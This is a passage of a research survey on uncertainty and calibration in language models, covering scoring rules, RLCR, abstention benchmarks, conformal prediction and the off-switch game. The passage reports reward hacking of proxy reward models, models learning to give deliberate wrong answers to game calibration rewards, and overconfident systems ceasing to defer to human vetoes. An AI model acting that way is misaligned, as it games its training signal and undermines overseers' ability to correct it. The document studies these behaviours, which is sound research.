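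A reward model may also favour confident wording. If annotators tend to prefer "The museum opens at ten" to "I think it opens at ten, but check", the reward model will learn to score certainty higher, whether or not the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) cites work by Leng and colleagues (2025) that addresses this overconfidence by including stated confidence scores in the reward model's training. It also cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so training that harms the calibration of one doesn't necessarily harm the other equally.

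More recent measurements are mixed. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, using many measures based on token probabilities. On about 420 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, many of the measures were less well calibrated after instruction tuning. For example, the probability of the chosen option was well calibrated for most models but very poorly calibrated for the tuned versions of all the Llama 2 and Mistral models. When the models answered the same questions without a list of options, some measures improved. The models are fairly old and have at most 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning can also include both SFT and preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which one made calibration worse.

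### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing never has a lower expected score. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with some made-up details.

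This matters because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

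They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then pays on average only if

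$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is nine points, so both models should abstain.

Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. With the scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because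 it now guessed when errors carried no penalty.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. An answer accompanied by "I'm only 30% sure" gets the same score as the same answer stated with certainty, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly or for exaggerating it. At least some of the exaggeration comes from earlier training. When Damani and colleagues asked a pretrained Qwen model to state its confidence, its figures were already far too high before any reinforcement learning.

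### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn from other examples. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every training document is true and many contain the answer "I don't know".

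The theorem also means that a model that makes no such errors can't be well calibrated as a predictor of text. A post-trained model that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know is worse at imitating web pages but more honest with its users, so some loss of this kind of calibration is desirable.

Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A likely explanation is that an example with an unfamiliar fact teaches the model both the fact and the habit of giving a specific answer when nothing it has learned supports one. If so, checking the dataset for errors won't help, because every answer in it may be true. The same example could be harmless for one model and harmful for another that doesn't know the fact.

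The pattern that Gekhman and colleagues found suggests stopping fine-tuning early. A developer could also test the model before fine-tuning and replace the answers it doesn't know in the training data with "I don't know". This would teach the model to abstain, but how well it learned to do so would depend on how well the test distinguished knowledge from lucky guesses.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model trains on its own answers. But if the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a well-founded answer, so training reinforces both.

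### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that takes the model's confidence into account. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason about a question, give an answer, analyse how uncertain it is and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

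$$R = z - (q - z)^2, \qquad z = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one costs $q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if $p = 0.6$, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. If the model could find an answer with $p = 0.8$, reporting 0.8 would earn 0.64.

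Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The other experiment used 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they also trained models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and trained separate classifiers to predict when those models were right. The table gives results on tasks like those in training and on five or six others, such as trivia and science questions.

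| Training data and method | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, with the better classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
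| Maths: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: the same, with the better classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other tasks it was wrong 46% of the time and had an ECE of 0.46. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would also have an ECE equal to its error rate, so this model's stated confidence was practically useless. RLCR largely fixed this on similar tasks with almost no loss of accuracy.

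RLCR's advantage was less clear at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the ordinary model's token probabilities. RLCR's advantage there was mainly that its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. On the other tasks, it also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

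Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but it used less than half as many tokens. A developer who wants to use fewer tokens could therefore leave out the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model on 500 examples with written uncertainty analyses before training it with RLCR on maths. This gave the lowest ECE on other tasks, 0.18, but reduced accuracy on those tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned.

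### When does it pay to answer wrongly?

A reward for calibration can favor wrong answers, because it is easy to be calibrated about an answer that is certainly wrong. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would earn $-0.24$ on average, but it could earn 0 by answering "Unknown" and stating a confidence of zero. RLCR removes this incentive by adding a point for a right answer, but only if the Brier score isn't weighted too heavily. If its weight is doubled, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is worse than the 0 for "Unknown" whenever $p$ is between 0 and one half.

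*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on several datasets to test whether models learn to exploit such rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy at each difficulty level of a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset.

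| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the Brier score doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right or wrong plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. The logarithmic score did more damage. Its penalty for confident errors has no limit, and honest answers score lower than deliberate errors until $p$ reaches about 0.65. However, models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. Doubling the Brier score barely changed accuracy on another maths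 dataset.

Tan and colleagues also show how RLCR relates to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine an exam with many thresholds $t$ instead of one. The model states a confidence $q$, which counts as answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one costs

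$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q^2$$

These are the rewards in RLCR. A developer who cares most about very reliable answers could give more weight to high thresholds, and the best report would still be $q = p$.

In most of the tests, Tan and colleagues found that models were most overconfident when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and progressively less so with rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. But a sound incentive doesn't guarantee good results. The most cautious reward they tested gives no advantage to wrong answers in theory, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1% with it.

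### Reasoning confidence and multiple answers

The small drop in accuracy from RLCR may also depend on the model. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths. Using RLCR instead of the right-or-wrong reward lowered average accuracy on similar tasks by two points for Qwen2.5-7B and by less than one for Qwen3-8B. For a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%.

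Their own method, RL-ARC, also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for expressing confidence in the reasoning. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%. ECE on other tasks fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

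If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer is right with probability 0.6, the model earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence of about 0.48 in the answer and 0.29 in the reasoning. RL-ARC thus rewards some underconfidence, though less with smaller weights. This may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident. For Qwen2.5-7B on other tasks, AUROC was 0.54 with both methods, which suggests that RL-ARC mostly lowered the model's confidence without helping it recognise its errors. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

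Giving a single answer with one confidence can also leave out useful alternatives. A doctor who suspects appendicitis but can't rule out a kidney stone should mention both. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that a model gives three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of all three. They trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical diagnosis, incomplete HotpotQA questions and programming. The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR, for which they sampled three separate answers. The accuracy and ECE figures are for a single answer, which for the new method is the first of the three.

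| Task and method | Right answers out of three | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: one answer at a time | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis: three together | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA: one answer at a time | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA: three together | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming: one answer at a time | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming: three together | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

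The new method found more right answers on all three tasks, partly because separate samples often repeated the same answer. In diagnosis, however, its first answer was right less often. A hospital would probably prefer the new method if it wanted a list of possibilities to check, but not if it would act only on the first answer.

The model was poorly calibrated on HotpotQA because it tended to make the confidences for its three answers add up to one, as if the right answer had to be among them. The right answer was there only 27% of the time, so the confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. Puri and colleagues had expected that training might correct this tendency, but it didn't.

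### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

RLCR's benefits only partly carry over to new tasks. After training on HotpotQA, the model's ECE was 0.03 on similar questions and 0.21 on other tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, but still too high for a user to rely on a stated confidence of 80%. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than one. The other tasks are mostly short questions with one right answer, so they are a fairly easy test.

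Long answers are harder because they can contain many claims, and a single confidence score for the whole answer would not tell the reader which claims to check. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that gives each sentence its own confidence score and a logarithmic reward based on whether a judge considers the sentence factually correct. This rewards only calibration, so a model could do well by writing trivially true sentences. A developer would also have to reward the model for including what the reader wants to know.

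Deciding what counts as right is also a problem. The proof for RLCR shows that a model scores best by reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, but the grader rejects a tenth of right answers because of their wording, the model learns to report 54%. Tan and colleagues leave open the problem of questions that lack necessary information. The model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or offer a guess with almost none. Both can be honest, and the grader's rules determine which one training rewards.

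Questions of value, such as whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, often have no answer that a program could check. A developer could still apply RLCR by using a reward model or a panel of people to judge replies, but the stated confidence would then predict those judgments. A reward model trained on the mistaken label in the dating conversation would score the board-game reply highly, and RLCR would train the policy to give that reply with high confidence.

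A model's confidence can mislead users even when it accurately predicts how many people would approve of its answer. If 60% of a panel would endorse the advice to choose a care home for a parent, 60% confidence is calibrated. But the user may think the model lacks some relevant fact, when the panel agrees on the facts and disagrees about what children owe their parents.

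## When should an uncertain model decline, ask or defer?

A confidence score is useful only if it changes what a system does. Under the simplest rule, the model answers if its confidence meets a threshold and declines otherwise. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 50 answers at 95% confidence, 30 at 70% and 20 at 40%. If it gives all 100 answers, it gets 23.5% wrong on average. With a threshold of 70%, it answers 80 questions and the error rate falls to about 14%. With a threshold of 95%, the error rate is 5%, but the model answers only 50 questions and withholds 29 answers that would have been right.

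The best threshold depends on how bad errors are compared with declining, as it does with scoring rules that penalise wrong answers. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that Chow published in 1970. If declining is a tenth as bad as an error, the rule is that a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

If a model can pass a question to a person, that person's ability matters too. The model should defer if its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the burden of asking. For example, a model that is 60% likely to be right gains nothing by deferring to someone who is 55% likely to be right. A model that is 85% likely to be right should still defer to a specialist who is right 99% of the time, provided that the burden of asking is less than 14% of the loss from an error.

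### How much human review does a threshold save?

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this trade-off on 750 clinical audits. An AI agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence, and any verdict below the threshold goes to a clinician. If a share $c$ of verdicts is accepted without review, the reliability of the whole system is

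$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and $a_h$ is the clinicians' accuracy on the rest. For each of 16 agents, the researchers chose a threshold on half of the cases. They then checked on the other half whether the system was at least 76% reliable, with 95% confidence. The table shows five of the agents. Accuracy and AUROC come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures from the second.

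| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Sent for review | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5 needed a quarter less review because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well confidence separated the two.

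Good ranking isn't enough. Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts best, but they needed far more review than MiniMax's because the nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. Gemini's stated confidence took only five values, and the only suitable threshold meant reviewing everything.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which may be generous, since the cases sent for review are probably harder than average. They calculated that reviewers would need to be right at least 68% of the time for the system to meet its target with Sonnet 5's threshold, and at least 81% with GPT-5.4's.

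### Do models decline or ask when they should?

Some questions have no good answer as asked, however much the model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and questions that nobody can yet answer. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A model passes if it says it doesn't know, adds a suitable caveat or points out what is missing.

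The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. They sometimes gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Training that rewards only right answers would likely have this effect.

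These models are now old. The small Llama model that judged their replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so slight differences between models mean little. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also notes that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A model that declines a maths problem beyond its ability therefore gets no credit.

If a user has left something out, asking is usually better than declining. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the same questions to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. They asked even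 less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

The real gap is probably smaller than these figures. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent awareness was a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The answering test also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

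Ordinary benchmarks may encourage the same habit, because a model that asks a clarifying question instead of answering would normally score zero. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions from popular datasets and found that between 16% and just over half were underspecified. Models did worse on these questions and improved when the researchers clarified the wording.

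A model that detects ambiguity must also make good use of the clarification it receives. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on models' activations to detect when a conversation lacked necessary information, and had the model ask a simulated user whenever the probe fired. Success on the final task was within 0.08 of what a perfect detector would have achieved. Yet across four models, asking when the probe fired did not reliably beat letting the model respond as usual. Most of the remaining shortfall came from how the models used the clarification. The probes also did no better than a classifier based only on which words appeared, so they may not have been detecting any internal signal that the model lacked information.

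### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen by trial and error comes with no promise about future errors. Conformal prediction provides one without requiring calibrated confidence. It works with any score, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For a multiple-choice question, a simple version has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
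2. Score each case by how badly the model did on it, for example one minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores. For $n$ cases and a target error rate $\alpha$, take the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and a 10% target, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than that threshold.

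If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option stays in the set. For example, if the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

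The system can use the size of the set to decide what to do next, answering if only one option remains and asking if several do. Lin and colleagues describe a robot planner, KnowNo, that uses this approach to request help when too many plans are plausible. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but its sets will be large, so it will ask constantly.

Long answers, such as biographies, need a different score because nobody can list all the possible ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims and remove the doubtful ones. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest confidence cut-off that removes every false claim. If an answer's claims have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the fourth is false, the cut-off must remove everything up to 0.6, including the true claim at 0.3. With 99 calibration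 answers, they apply the 90th smallest cut-off to new answers. On average, at least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claim, though some may meet this standard only because they contain very few claims.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, decide which whole outputs to trust. They train a predictor of whether an output meets some standard, such as a radiology report agreeing with an expert's. For each new output, they count the unacceptable calibration outputs that the predictor rated at least as highly as the new one, add one, and divide by the number of calibration outputs plus one. If 3 of 99 calibration outputs were unacceptable and rated that highly, the result is $4/100 = 0.04$. A low value means unacceptable outputs rarely receive such a high rating.

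The method then releases as many outputs as it can while keeping the expected share of bad ones below the target. With 100 new reports and a 10% target, it can release the best 40 if the 40th lowest value is at most $0.10 \times 40/100 = 0.04$. The remaining 60 go to a human. This guarantee applies specifically to the outputs people will rely on, unlike one that averages over all outputs.

All of these guarantees are averages. Suppose that 80% of questions are common and 20% are rare, and that the sets contain the right option for 97% of the common questions but only 62% of the rare ones. The overall rate is exactly 90%, but a user with a rare question gets much less protection than that. If rare questions later grow to half of the traffic, the overall rate drops to about 80% because the calibration cases no longer resemble the new ones, and the developer can't detect this from the calculation.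 Fresh calibration data can restore the guarantee, but somebody must notice the change and label new cases. Even without any change, the long-run rate depends on which calibration cases are used. With 99 cases, it typically varies by about three percentage points around its average.

### Uncertainty about what people want

Besides being unsure of a fact or of the user's meaning, a system may be unsure whether people would want what it is about to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this case with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human veto it. The robot's goal is whatever the human values, but only the human knows what that is.

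Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a faultless human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. In general, if $U$ is the action's unknown value,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

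The left side is the value of leaving the decision to the human, and the right side is the most value the robot can get by deciding alone. The robot accepts oversight because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks, so nobody has to add obedience as a separate goal.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human decides at random, waiting is worth 1.25, half the 2.5 the robot gets by acting. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$ in either direction, waiting is worth $7 - 11.5\,\varepsilon$, so the robot should defer as long as the human errs less than about 39% of the time.

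That room shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good. By its estimate, acting is now worth 8.75 and waiting 8.48, so it acts. If the 95% is justified, overruling a fallible human is the better choice by the robot's own standard. But if the true probability is still 70%, acting is worth 2.5 and waiting 5.85. The robot does the same calculation in both cases, so an overconfident system stops deferring when it most needs a check. A system that had wrongly ruled out the human's actual objection would go further and treat every veto as a mistake.

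The argument also assumes a system that tries to serve the human's goal but is uncertain about what that goal is. Ordinary RLHF does not create such a system, because it trains the policy to raise a single score without estimating how far that score might be from what people want. The off-switch game is therefore better read as a reason to represent uncertainty about goals than as evidence that current models will accept correction.

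### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's early mistakes can spoil everything that follows. As in the earlier ten-step example, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates the chance of an error-free run when errors cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues measured this with a Qwen agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The product of its success rates over the first 20 steps was 49%, but it completed those steps without an error 62% of the time. Multiplying agents' stated confidence in each step gives too high a figure, because small amounts of overconfidence build up. In a test with chains of four questions, this raised calibration error from 0.16–0.20 per step to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

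Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. The table shows the agents' average stated chance of success minus their actual success rate, in percentage points. HotpotQA runs lasted up to six steps and ALFWorld runs up to 50.

| Agent and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
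| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 observations. A likely reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. On ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted failure well, while Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, so they tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number, so the value of stated confidence has to be measured for each use. Averaging over all steps would have hidden the drift, because the first Qwen agent's early and late errors partly cancel.

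The warning also came too late to help. In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents were about 85% confident in that action, which seems to be no lower than usual. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 8–10% of them, largely because it ran out of steps.

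Clarification also tends to help less the later it comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. On one set of tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time if the information arrived a tenth of the way through. This fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as never supplying it. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway. In code repair, learning about a missing constraint still helped nine tenths of the way through, so the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none doesn't hold for all their results.

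When these agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%, far too late to clear up an unclear goal. Asking more often isn't enough. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks, found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Across all models, a judge found that the agent asked too little in 26% of the trials where it asked something, and in 48% of the failed ones.

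Conformal guarantees also weaken over many steps. An agent's earlier actions affect the cases it meets later, which may not resemble the calibration data. Even if the chance of error were guaranteed to be at most 1% at every step, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps could be as high as 20%.

A threshold on the risk of failure also doesn't account for whether intervening would help. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which isn't. An agent could be equally unsure about both actions, but only the email clearly justifies interrupting someone. Lin and colleagues argue that a system should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, though researchers have no standard way to measure this yet.

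A cruder safeguard is to forbid whole classes of irreversible action before the agent starts, so that safety depends less on its confidence at each step. These limits work only if the agent obeys them or the surrounding software enforces them.

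## Can a reward model's uncertainty limit reward hacking?

A reward model scores every reply, including replies unlike anything annotators compared, and RLHF moves the policy towards whichever replies score highest. If developers knew how uncertain each score was, they could lower the scores that rest on little data. In experiments, this usually reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, mainly because reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

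### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the recorded pairs, so the reward model's scores for replies unlike those in the pairs are extrapolations and can be far off. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 equally good replies to a prompt, of which 990 resemble the training data and ten do not. The reward model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is one point for the familiar replies and three points for the unfamiliar ones. If a developer picks the highest-scoring reply, it will be one of the ten unfamiliar replies about three quarters of the time, and its score will be several points too high.

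Reinforcement learning does this repeatedly. Each step makes overrated replies more common, so the policy moves further from the replies that annotators compared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from reward hacking. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the large model. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

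They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold scores fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

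The proxy reward model seems to make two kinds of error. If its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in the gold score. This noise slows the gold score's rise but never makes it fall. The fall must have another cause, most likely a pattern that the proxy learned from the training data and that doesn't hold outside it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

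Larger reward models and more data improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy can move given the preference data behind its reward model, and notes that earlier work often took the reward model as given.

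At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. It makes sense, though, because the penalty measures how much the policy has changed, not where the reward model is wrong.

DPO has a similar problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

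All of this concerns the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Errors in the labels themselves come on top.

### Estimating how uncertain a score is

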